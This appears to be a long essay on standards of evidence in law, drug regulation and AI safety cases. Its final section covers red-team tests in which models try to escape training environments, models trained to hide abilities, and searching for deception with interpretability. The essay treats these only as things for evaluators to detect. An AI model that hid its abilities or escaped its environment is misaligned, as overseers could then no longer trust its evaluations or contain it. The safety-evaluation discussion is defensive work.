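Michael Pardo thinks theories of legal proof should start from how courts judge whether evidence is sufficient. In *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (2026), he argues that philosophers have neglected this judgment and concentrated on finding the correct verdict. In American courts, jurors compare the explanations the parties supply and may consider others, but don't have to. The reasonable-jury test is a low bar, so in cases that go to a jury the evidence is generally sufficient for either verdict. In *Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence* (2025), Allen, Pardo and colleagues likewise argue that evidence law aims for minimal rationality, not the most rational decision possible.

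Pardo's example of the tenant on the badly lit staircase comes from *Muckler v. Buchl*, which Minnesota's highest court decided in 1967. A 55-year-old woman fell, broke her hip and died less than four months later, and her husband sued the building's owner. A witness who was on the stairs said it was too dark to see the steps, but had not seen her fall. The court called the case close, since she might have fallen in good light too. It upheld the verdict for the husband because the evidence counted against the other explanations. The stairs had no other defect, nobody had noticed any symptoms of her diabetes as she started down, and there was testimony that she never drank.

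Nobody in the case knew the probability that darkness had caused the fall, so Pardo concludes that no such figure could have made the evidence sufficient. The jurors' own confidence could not have made it sufficient either, because then any verdict would be acceptable, however weak the evidence. Someone who thinks proof is a matter of probability can answer that ruling out the other explanations made darkness a more probable cause, even if nobody could say how probable. The Minnesota court said it was "working in the field of probability". Pardo describes the court's reasons well but doesn't show that they had nothing to do with probability.

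Judges reason similarly when the standard of proof is higher. In *O'Laughlin v. O'Brien* (2009), prosecutors said a man had attacked someone in an apartment to steal money for drugs. But the attacker had left a purse containing cash and some jewelry in plain sight, and no physical evidence connected the man to the attack, although there was a lot of blood. A federal appeals court held that no reasonable jury could have found him guilty beyond a reasonable doubt.

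Pardo uses this account of the courts to criticize other theories. Larry Laudan wanted a criminal standard that would produce a chosen ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. If judges could tell exactly whether the evidence met such a standard, juries would have almost nothing left to decide. But if they can't, and different juries may properly reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, it is hard to see how the standard could produce the ratio. Pardo also thinks Gardiner asks too much of civil claimants, who would have to rule out possibilities that the other side never raised.

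Describing accurately what courts do does not justify it. Martin Smith finds it deeply troubling that two courts could reach different verdicts on equivalent evidence. Pardo replies that a case goes to a jury because either verdict is permissible. That explains the practice but does not make it fair to the person convicted. Pardo accepts that philosophers may have good reasons to criticize the law, if they first describe it correctly.

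### Knowing when to stop

A critic might say that judging evidence by its use gives no stopping point. Planners who had asked about mothers-in-law could have gone on to ask about landlords, floods and the price of rice. Hortal's *Evidence-based policies, nudge theory and Nancy Cartwright* describes the searches Cartwright recommends for supporting factors and causal principles, but planners could know where to look and still not know when to stop.

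Cartwright and Stegenga suggest some shortcuts. Officials who need to know only whether a policy will improve matters, not by how much, can ignore most other causes of the outcome. They need only check that no other cause is strong enough to outweigh the policy's effect. A low-cholesterol diet, for example, won't prolong the life of a man who is to be executed in the morning. Officials can also trace the steps from the policy to its result and ask what each step requires.

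A more general rule from decision theory is to stop investigating when no realistic answer to the next question would change the decision, or when getting the answer would take more time or money than it is worth. If a district will adopt a tutoring program when the probability of success is above 60%, and the evidence puts it at 85%, the district can skip a question whose worst realistic answer would lower it to 70%. People who grade evidence by degree also need a rule like this, since they can't tell from a grade whether to collect more evidence. In court, the parties' explanations help limit the search, but this works well only if both sides can afford to investigate. An official planning a nutrition program may have no opponent with a reason to ask about the role of mothers-in-law.

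### Bias and review

Motivated reasoning is a more serious problem. An official who likes a program can call a distant trial relevant, and one who dislikes it can always find some local difference. Cartwright complains that economists can explain almost any behavior as the pursuit of utility if they are free to decide what counts as utility in each case. The same complaint would apply to her own method if planners could keep rewriting the shared causal principle to fit every result. One safeguard is to make planners list the supporting conditions before a program starts and give evidence for each, much as drug companies have to fix a significance level before a trial. Rankings of studies leave less room for bias, so they are safer when the people judging relevance stand to gain from the answer.

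Judgments of this kind are also hard to review. The legal scholar Suja Thomas, one of the critics who call the reasonable jury a fiction, points out that judges disagree about which cases should go to trial. Pardo answers with *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). Huddleston, charged with selling stolen videotapes, said he had not known they were stolen. Prosecutors wanted to show that he had earlier sold stolen televisions. The Supreme Court applied the lower standard of Rule 104(b) and pointed to the televisions' low price, the large number for sale and the lack of a bill of sale. A judge who believed Huddleston could still see that those facts might persuade a jury, and an appeals court could check that they were in the record.

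Cartwright, discussing how to predict what a policy will do in a single case, similarly argues that courts make mistakes about who caused what, but nobody suggests that they might as well flip a coin. Both replies show that a reviewer can examine the reasons for a judgment, but they don't make the judgment predictable. Any statistician can confirm that a result missed a significance level of 0.025, whereas two careful judges can list the same facts and disagree about whether an explanation is plausible. Pardo admits that the line between possible and plausible explanations is imprecise.

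### Grading each claim a decision needs

Officials can combine the practice-oriented view with grading by degree. They would list the claims that their decision depends on and grade the evidence for each one. A district considering the tutoring program might produce a table like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring raised scores in the trial schools | Two randomized trials | High |
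| The gain depends on help at home | Comparison of children within the trials | Moderate |
| The district can hire good tutors | Number of past applicants | Low |
| Most local children have help at home | One principal's impression | Very low |

Averaging the four grades would hide the problem, because a third trial could not make up for the missing information about local families. The district should survey parents instead of waiting for another trial. A national body could grade the claims about the trials once for everyone and publish the conditions that the program needs, leaving each district to grade the claims about its own schools. The grades a district needs depend on what it plans to do. If it offers tutoring after school, a child without help at home loses little, so the evidence may not have to be as strong as it would if tutoring replaced ordinary reading lessons.

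## Choosing between a fixed rule, case-by-case judgement and a provisional decision

A school district decides about a tutoring program once, but the FDA decides about dozens of new drugs a year and courts hear thousands of injury claims. Institutions that make the same kind of decision repeatedly can fix in advance what evidence will be enough, judge each case when it arrives, or make a provisional decision and revisit it when more evidence comes in.

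A speed limit is a fixed rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed calls for case-by-case judgment. Lawyers call such an instruction a "standard", a term unrelated to standards of proof. The table lists what one might expect of each design before seeing how it works in practice.

| | Fixed rule | Case-by-case judgment | Provisional decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High, since applicants know what to show | Low until past decisions accumulate | High at first, then low, since the decision may be reversed |
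| Accuracy in unusual cases | Poor unless the drafters foresaw them | Good if the decision-maker is informed and impartial | Good if the later evidence arrives |
| Cost | High to write, low to apply | Low to write, high to apply | A further study and a second decision |
| Resistance to manipulation | Little discretion to exploit, but a known line to aim at | No line to aim at, but people to influence | Weak if the applicant gains by delaying the study |
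| Ease of review | Check whether the case met the condition | Check whether the reasons were acceptable | Check deadlines and results |

### When it pays to write the rule first

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from a vaguer standard, whose content a court sets afterward. Which is cheaper therefore depends largely on how often the question comes up.

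Suppose a detailed rule for testing a class of products would cost an agency $10 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each product. Case-by-case judgment would cost $1 million to set up and $500,000 per product. The rule is cheaper if the agency expects 23 or more products. Companies also save money, because they don't each have to pay for advice about what a vague law requires.

Kaplow separates the choice between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgement from the common complaint that rules cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should cover. Lawmakers can write a rule with many exceptions, and a court can apply a vague law crudely. A simple rule will be inaccurate in unusual cases, but a detailed rule can avoid this if lawmakers can foresee those cases.

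He assumes that the regulator can find out what it costs companies to comply. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) drop that assumption in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. When a company alone knows its costs, case-by-case judgement lets it act strategically in ways that a rule would prevent. For example, it might exaggerate how hard it would be to do better in the hope of lenient treatment.

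### Two trials or an expert committee

Andreoletti and Teira, in *Rules versus Standards*, apply this analysis to drugs. They illustrate the problem of unusual cases with a bar that bans dogs. The ban keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but doesn't cover bears. Similarly, a rule to approve any drug with two positive randomized trials will sometimes reject a good drug or approve a bad one. They ask whether judging each drug on all the relevant evidence, as they take Nancy Cartwright to recommend, would lead to fewer mistakes.

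The FDA uses something like case-by-case judgment when its reviewers disagree about a drug. It can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. Andreoletti and Teira find no sign that these committees do better than a fixed rule. The FDA usually convenes a committee because the evidence is in dispute, yet members voted unanimously for 66% of the drugs they recommended. These included the painkillers Celebrex in 1998 and Vioxx in 1999. Both later turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Vioxx left the market.

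Committees are also open to influence. A study of 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011 found that members with financial ties to drug companies tended to side with the company seeking approval, especially when the evidence was ambiguous and judgement therefore mattered most. The philosopher Justin Biddle proposed a more adversarial system, in which two teams of advocates argue before a panel of independent scientists. Andreoletti and Teira doubt that the teams would be evenly matched. Merck, the maker of Vioxx, set aside $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims, while one of the largest American patient organizations had a total income of $865 million in 2017.

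They conclude that anyone who wants to replace the rule should show that the alternative makes fewer mistakes at a reasonable cost. As a rough benchmark, they note that fewer than 2% of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. They suggest that regulators test other methods in a pilot committee.

The demand for a test is reasonable, but the comparison with committees is weak. Committees get the difficult drugs, so they could make as many mistakes as the ordinary process and still judge evidence better. Andreoletti and Teira have no withdrawal rate for committee decisions. Vioxx and Celebrex had also succeeded in trials, so a rule that counted positive trials would not have stopped them.

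The FDA's rule is also less mechanical than Andreoletti and Teira suggest. Its staff must decide whether each trial was well controlled, and by the time they wrote, the agency was approving many drugs on the basis of one trial. The 2026 draft guidance leaves even more to judgment. In practice, the choice is how much discretion to allow and at which points in the decision.

### Newer methods under commercial pressure

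In *Current philosophical perspectives on drug approval in the real world*, Landes and Auker-Howlett (2024) think the present system does worse than a 2% error rate suggests. A drug can cause serious harm without leaving the market. Of 222 new treatments the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, only three were withdrawn, but 43 received a new boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind. Regulators can also be slow to act. Of 95 drugs withdrawn somewhere in the world because of deaths, 47% were withdrawn more than two years after the first reported death.

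Landes and Auker-Howlett cite a review of 216 drugs by Germany's health technology agency, which found a considerable or major benefit over standard care for 25% of them and no proof of added benefit for 58%. They infer that regulators often approve drugs that hardly work. The German figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because a drug can work well without being better than standard care. Similarly, new warnings may show that monitoring is working. Their evidence does show that withdrawals alone are a poor measure of mistaken approvals.

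Landes and Auker-Howlett are no more optimistic about the alternatives, such as EBM+, a program that would have assessors examine evidence of mechanisms alongside trials. Its supporters argue that companies would find it harder to manipulate, partly because independent scientists do most studies of mechanisms. Landes and Auker-Howlett reply that companies leave these studies to others only because they don't yet win approvals, and that companies would pay for them if they did. Laboratory studies cost much less than trials, and a company could try many cell lines, animal species and computer models until one suggested a suitable mechanism. Researchers can commit in advance to one way of analyzing a trial, but this is much harder for a varied program of laboratory work.

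Another proposal, E-Synthesis, would estimate the probability that a drug causes a particular harm. It combines trials, laboratory work and other evidence in a network of probabilities, and adjusts each study for features such as its length and who paid for it. Someone has to choose many probabilities, including how much a company's sponsorship should count against a study. Past studies could supply some of them, but someone would still have to decide which studies are similar enough. Landes and Auker-Howlett fear that companies would influence these choices, leading regulators to approve more unsafe drugs.

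No regulator has used either method to approve drugs, so this is informed speculation, as they acknowledge. Companies would gain from manipulation only if evidence of a mechanism could make up for a weaker trial. If they had to pass the usual trials and show a mechanism as well, manipulation could at worst make the extra requirement worthless. E-Synthesis would at least let critics see and challenge its assumptions, which is an advantage over a committee's unexplained vote, but only if somebody has the money and data to do so.

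Access to data was the problem with Tamiflu, an influenza drug that governments spent billions stockpiling. Roche had run at least 107 trials, and the European Medicines Agency relied on ten. Reviewers who eventually obtained the rest concluded that the drug's claimed benefits did not outweigh its known harms. No method of weighing evidence can correct for trials that assessors never see, so Landes and Auker-Howlett would require companies to register every supporting study, with its planned analysis, before it starts.

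### A significance level as a deterrent

If companies respond to the rules, a regulator should consider how its standard affects which drugs they test. By Kaplan's formula, a one-sided significance level of 5% suits a regulator who thinks approving a useless drug is 19 times as bad as rejecting a working one, at least if nothing is known about the drug beforehand. That ratio is unlikely to be right for every disease. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, gives a different reason for a strict level, which is that it stops companies from testing drugs they know to be useless.

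Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion to the company. At a 5% level, a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. The expected return is then $50 million, which only covers the cost of the trial, so the company has no reason to run it. At a 10% level it would expect a profit of $50 million, and at 2.5% a loss of $25 million. A company whose drug works and has a 90% chance of passing expects to make $850 million.

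The level that just removes the profit from testing a useless drug is the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. Repeating the trial doesn't help a company with a useless drug, because it has to pay each time. A stricter level stops no more useless drugs, since companies were already not testing them, but it rejects more drugs that work.

*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) estimates this level for real drugs. The final stage of trials cost an average of $119.2 million, and Tetenov puts the average value of approval at about $802 million, which gives a level of 14.9%. The best-selling tenth of drugs earn about 5.5 times as much as the average, which gives a level of 2.7% for them. These are rough averages because he had no figures for individual drugs, but they suggest that the usual 2.5% is strict enough to deter companies from testing useless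 drugs in all but the most lucrative markets.

With the same average figures, a company could expect a profit of about $105 million from testing a useless drug at the 27.9% significance level that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for pancreatic cancer. A regulator that adopted that level would need another way to keep useless drugs out.

Tetenov's basic argument assumes that companies know whether their drugs work, but often they don't. Suppose a drug in the $50 million example has a one-in-ten chance of working. It passes 13.5% of the time (9% because it works and 4.5% by luck), so the company expects a profit of $85 million and runs the trial. A third of such drugs that pass will be useless. Tetenov shows that, under some further assumptions, an uncertain company will test a drug at the deterrent level only if approving the drugs that pass would do more good than harm on average. This gives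 patients as a group some protection, but those who take a useless drug still don't benefit from it.

Companies can also get several chances at approval for the price of one trial. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wuthrich and Niehaus, 2021) argues that regulators should adjust for the number of hypotheses to the extent that testing more of them does not cost more. Suppose the $50 million trial measures five independent outcomes, and success on any one at the 5% level is enough for approval. A useless drug then has a 23% chance of approval, worth about $226 million. If each outcome needed its own $50 million trial, the company would spend $250 million for the same chance and lose money on average.

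In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) also let companies choose their trial sizes, and count useful drugs that go untested among the regulator's mistakes. Using rough public figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, they find that a 5% significance level is about right for a drug with median revenue. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, the right level would be between 10% and 20%, because a stricter one might make the drug unprofitable to test.

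Taken literally, this would mean requiring weaker evidence for drugs with smaller markets, even when the diseases they treat are no more severe. A government can instead keep the standard of evidence the same and change the costs and rewards of developing the drugs, as the US Orphan Drug Act does for rare diseases. That keeps useful drugs profitable without asking patients to accept more doubt about whether they work, although taxpayers or other patients then pay for it.

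### How results cluster around the line

A known threshold gives companies a target. A company whose result narrowly misses it could try another analysis or leave the trial unreported. If many companies did this, there would be too few reported results just short of the threshold and too many just past it.

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for this pattern in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant. They collected 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 drug trials. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. The threshold was 5%, counting differences in either direction, which is equivalent to the 2.5% one-sided level.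 The trials were in phase II, which usually tests a drug on a small number of patients, or phase III, which is larger and matters most for approval.

Adda and colleagues found no spike just past the threshold, although other researchers have found such spikes in academic journals. But in phase III trials run by companies outside the ten largest, the number of results jumped at the threshold and stayed high beyond it. They think this may be because some smaller companies withheld disappointing results. There was no comparable jump for less important outcomes, which suggests that the money at stake contributed to the jump.

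Companies also reported a higher share of significant results in phase III (70.6%) than in phase II (45.7%), while in trials run by universities, government agencies and other non-commercial sponsors the share stayed at about 35%. One innocent explanation is that companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II, so those that reach phase III should do better.

To test this, the researchers matched phase II trials with later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They then estimated how many phase III successes to expect if companies had simply dropped the weaker drugs.

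| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Part that dropping weaker drugs does not explain | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

The unexplained part of the rise is small enough to be chance for the largest companies, but it is most of the rise for smaller ones. The study can't show what caused the unexplained part, or detect manipulation that happens before the trial, such as choosing a weak comparison treatment. Its method also assumes that a drug should do about as well in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. Still, the fixed threshold seems to have led to much less tampering than one might fear, at least among companies that deal with regulators often and have a reputation to lose.

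A regulator could respond to p-hacking by making the significance threshold stricter for all companies. In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, McCloskey and Michaillat estimate from research in medicine and the social sciences that correcting for p-hacking requires about one-fifth of the usual significance level, or 1% instead of 5%. In drug trials, this would reject some working drugs from honest companies to guard against a problem that Adda and colleagues found mainly in smaller companies. Checking whether smaller companies have reported all their trials would target the problem more directly.

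### Courts that scale the outcome to the evidence

A fixed rule and a committee both end in a yes or a no, but some courts instead scale the amount they award. The usual example is a doctor who negligently fails to diagnose a disease. If the patient would more likely than not have died even with proper care, the family gets nothing under the ordinary civil standard.

In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts instead upheld damages in proportion to a patient's lost chance of survival. A doctor had failed to investigate symptoms of stomach cancer, and the jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time. It valued the death at $875,000, and the family received 37.5% of that, or $328,125. The family still had to prove that the doctor was more likely than not negligent and that the negligence had reduced the patient's chance. English law allows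 such awards less readily. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy fell from a tree and a hospital missed his hip injury for five days. The trial judge awarded a quarter of the full damages because prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding a permanent disability. The House of Lords overturned the award because the fall had probably made the disability inevitable.

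Proportional damages improve incentives by matching what a defendant pays to the harm it causes. Suppose a clinic's negligence costs each of 100 patients a 40% chance of survival, and a court values each death at $1 million. The negligence causes about 40 deaths, or $40 million of harm, but under the ordinary standard the clinic pays nothing. If the lost chance were 60%, it would pay $100 million for $60 million of harm. With proportional damages, it pays $40 million in the first case and $60 million in the second.

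The individual awards are less accurate. At 40%, every family gets $400,000, although 40 of them should have received $1 million and 60 nothing. The errors total $48 million, compared with $40 million if the court had rejected every claim. Proportional damages therefore work better for defendants who face many similar claims, such as hospitals or drug manufacturers, than for a one-off dispute between two people. California's market-share ruling in *Sindell* fits this pattern.

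For centuries, Scotland had a graded verdict in criminal cases, and juries could find a defendant guilty, not guilty or "not proven". The last two were both acquittals with the same legal effect, and judges did not explain the difference to jurors. Many people understood "not proven" to mean that the jury suspected the defendant but did not have enough evidence. Critics said that it left acquitted people under suspicion and victims without a clear answer. Its defenders considered it a safeguard in a country where eight of 15 jurors were enough to convict.

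A 2019 study for the Scottish Government, using 64 mock juries, found that jurors were less likely to favor conviction when the "not proven" verdict was available, and that they disagreed about what it meant. In 2025 the Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the verdict and to require at least two-thirds of jurors for a conviction. Scotland's experience is evidence against using a category that nobody defines. It is weaker evidence against the multi-verdict courts that Ross discusses, because each of their verdicts would have its own consequences, while "not proven" had none of its own.

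### Approving a drug before the last trial

Accelerated approval, which the FDA has used since 1992, lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

The record of such follow-up studies is poor. Landes and Auker-Howlett cite a review in which companies finished only about half of the studies they were supposed to carry out after approval on time or within five to six years. They also cite an analysis of new uses for FDA-approved drugs, in which later trials confirmed the drug's superior efficacy in fewer than a third of cases. The other uses did not necessarily fail, since some may never have been tested in a suitable trial.

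In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 cancer drug uses that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, all at least five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, in some cases because of further results on a surrogate. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still undecided.

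In 2019, Biogen stopped two identical trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm) because they seemed likely to fail. A fuller analysis then found that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee voted on whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes.

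The FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval anyway in June 2021, because it clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Biogen had about nine years to confirm that this helped patients. Three committee members resigned in protest, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether aducanumab slows decline. Amyloid clearance may still have some value as a surrogate for benefit to patients, since lecanemab, a related drug that also clears amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a full trial.

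A provisional decision may take years to reverse, even after a clear negative result. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. The company had a strong incentive to contest the withdrawal, which the FDA had to justify.

In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the withdrawal process. Landes and Auker-Howlett would go further and have approvals lapse automatically if the follow-up study is late or disappointing. They would also put an expiry date on any approval where the benefits only slightly outweigh the risks. The company would then have to produce evidence to keep its drug on the market, instead of the agency having to justify removing it.

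One weakness of a strict version of accelerated approval is that it covers only the approvals regulators choose to label provisional. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a *JAMA* study of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades. Most of the approvals were regular ones, for new uses of existing drugs, and relied on surrogate endpoints. A regular approval does not depend on a later trial, so tougher deadlines for accelerated approval would not affect those drugs.

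### Working out whether to wait

Whether a regulator should wait for more evidence depends on how likely the evidence is to change its decision, how much a better decision would be worth, and what patients lose in the meantime. Decision theorists call the expected improvement in the decision the value of information.

Suppose a drug has a 70% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 150 units of harm. Approving it now is worth

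0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.

A regulator who knew for certain whether the drug worked would approve it only if it did, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100, or 70. Perfect information is therefore worth 45, and waiting for it is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the expected value by less than that. Real trials are less informative. One that passes 90% of good drugs and 2.5% of harmful ones would raise the expected value of the decision to about 62, which would justify a delay that reduces it by up to 37.

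The value of information is highest when the evidence is close to the threshold. In this example, approval breaks even at a 60% chance that the drug works, and at that point perfect information is worth 60. At 95% it is worth only 7.5, because the regulator would almost certainly approve the drug anyway. A pass-fail decision doesn't show how strong the evidence is, which a regulator needs to know to decide whether more evidence is worth having.

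Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, propose building this calculation into the legal standard. They would define the evidence for a drug as substantial when patients would lose at least as much health by waiting for further research as they would be expected to gain from a better decision. The standard would no longer require a fixed number of trials.

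In one worked example, an imaginary disease affects 500 new patients a year, and a cure gives ten years of good health. Early results put the chance of a cure at 65% with a new drug and 55% with the existing treatment, but both figures are uncertain. Another trial would take two years to report, and patients would lose an estimated 127.4 years of good health because of the delay. But the trial would make doctors less likely to go on using the worse treatment, which would save an average of 0.087 years for each of 5,000 future patients, or about 435 years in total. The trial would therefore gain about 308 more years than the delay would lose, so the evidence is not yet substantial.

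The result depends heavily on how one counts the harm from waiting. Krebs and colleagues include only the health that patients lose during the two years, as if they could switch to the new drug later and lose nothing more. If each patient instead has only one chance of a cure, the 900 who get the old treatment during the delay would each lose a tenth of ten years on average, or about 900 years in total. That is more than twice what the research would save, so the regulator should then approve the drug at once.

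Their second example adds a preference for risk. The new drug has an estimated 39% chance of a cure, compared with 34% for the existing treatment. A risk-neutral regulator should wait for research, which has a net benefit of about 463 years. But Krebs and colleagues suggest that it can be rational to seek risk when existing treatments have failed patients, and that this would encourage companies to invest. When they give extra value to health produced by a treatment with more uncertain effects, research has a net loss of about 174 years, and the regulator should approve the drug.

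Under this formula a drug scores higher when its effects are less certain, so a company could improve its drug's score by running a smaller trial. That is a serious defect, given the evidence about how companies respond to a threshold. Patients with no good options may well prefer a gamble, but a regulator could take their preferences into account more safely by asking how much they value the possible benefits and harms, without giving credit for uncertainty itself.

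The calculation can also compare waiting with provisional approval. Suppose doctors will use the drug with the 70% chance for ten years, its good or harm is spread evenly over that time, and a decisive trial takes two years. The table assumes that the trial costs nothing and that the regulator can withdraw a harmful drug immediately.

| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Approve now and do no more research | 25 |
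| Wait two years for the trial | 56 |
| Approve provisionally, and the trial finishes on time | 61 |
| Approve provisionally, with a 50% chance that the trial never finishes | 43 |

If the trial is certain to finish, provisional approval is the best choice, because patients also get the drug's expected benefit in the first two years. If only half of such trials ever finish, waiting is better. The break-even point is 86%, so a regulator in this position should approve the drug provisionally only if it is at least that confident that the trial will finish on time and that the regulator itself will act on the result. It can more easily be that confident if the trial has already enrolled its patients, or if the approval expires on the day the results are due.

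## Deciding which evidence counts in an AI safety case

The FDA has told drug companies what kind of study it will count, but AI developers deciding whether to release a model have no such guide. They may have test scores, reports from people they asked to attack the model, expert opinions and early research on the model's inner workings, but reviewers have not agreed on which of these to accept. Some developers have begun to organize this material as a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and another before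 public release.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the system, who can use it and how, and how long the case will stay valid. The objective defines how safe the system must be. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, so the developer has the burden of proof, as a drug company does.

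Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transportation, where companies once had to follow set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of a whole system. In nuclear power, a regulator may now have to approve a safety case before it licenses a plant. Critics of safety cases think they give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

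### A model that lacks a dangerous ability

The simplest safety case is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through one about hacking. Developers of more capable models have to make a harder argument, such as that their safeguards will hold.

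In a simplified version, the developer claims that for the next year, people without technical security skills who use Model M through the company's website will not get enough help from it to attack a power grid. The developer lists the easiest dangerous attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Since it can't test the model on a real power grid, it instead makes a claim about puzzles in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. Each step depends on a further claim, for example that the puzzles resemble real attacks.

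| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found the easiest dangerous attacks | Review by a national cybersecurity agency | Methods that governments keep secret |
| A model that fails the puzzles would fail at real attacks | Scores of people with known skills on the same puzzles | Testers chose puzzles that the model does badly |
| The model scores below a cybersecurity apprentice | Test results that a second team has checked | Mistakes in running or scoring the test |
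| Testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried | Attackers have better training data |
| The case will hold for a year | Forecast of gains from new tools, with a safety margin | Faster progress than the forecast |

Only the third row is a test score. If a developer published only that score, the other four claims would have no support, and running the same test again would not provide any.

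*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types so that developers can see what support each claim needs. Here the developer claims that the model itself lacks the ability to hack. If the model could hack but a filter blocked the requests, the claim would be about the filter, and the developer would need results from attempts to get past it instead of puzzle scores. Lee and colleagues also want each case to list the changes that would require a new check, such as giving the model access to another tool.

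### Four questions for each item

A reviewer could decide which evidence to admit by adapting the Daubert factors, which judges use to screen expert testimony. The most useful questions are how often the test gives wrong results, whether a result could prove the claim wrong, whether the testers followed a fixed procedure, and whether anyone independent has checked the work.

A capability test can miss an ability that a model has or report one that the model lacks. A developer can estimate how often the test misses an ability by trying it on models known to have that ability, including models trained to hide it. Suppose the test finds the ability in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 1% of those that don't. A negative result is then about five times as likely from a model without the ability (99%) as from a model with it (20%).

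In a red-team exercise, people or other AI systems try to make a system misbehave. For example, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the closed environments where it trains new ones. If 300 similar attempts all fail, each attempt could still have about a 1% chance of success, because at that rate 300 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. This estimate applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried.

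Experts' error rates can be measured too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, recommends risk analyst Roger Cooke's procedure for combining experts' estimates. The experts also answer test questions whose answers the organizers can check, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight. This helps only if the test questions resemble the real one, which is doubtful when the real question is about an ability that no model has yet shown.

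Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does by examining its internal workings. They can test a method by planting a known behavior in several models and counting how often the method finds it. Until they have done so, finding no sign of deception in a model is weak evidence that there is none, because they don't know how often the method would miss it.

A testable claim is specific enough for some result to contradict it. "The model cannot help attackers" is too vague, but "the model scores below an apprentice on these 40 puzzles" could prove false. A red team should likewise decide beforehand what would count as a successful attack. An expert who thinks a model is harmless can predict its score on a test it hasn't taken. If interpretability researchers think a certain component makes a model refuse dangerous requests, they can switch it off and see whether the model still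 refuses.

Fixed procedures are harder to apply because real attackers don't follow one. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving their prompts, tools and extra training until more effort brings little gain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers must similarly use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, and these methods must match the capabilities of potential misusers. A developer can still fix the puzzles, the scoring and the rule for when to stop. It can set a red team's hours and level of access while leaving the choice of attacks open. For an expert panel, it can fix the wording of the questions and how to combine the answers. For an interpretability study, it can fix which parts of the model to examine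 and what would count as a finding.

Capability tests are the easiest evidence to check independently, since reviewers can rerun a selection of them, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. A second red team is worth hiring because it may find different weaknesses from the first. A second panel of experts adds little if its members all rely on the same company report. Outsiders usually can't check an interpretability result unless the developer gives them access to the model's internals. Navaie wants researchers to disclose any access they had that an outside team would lack, so that readers can allow for it.

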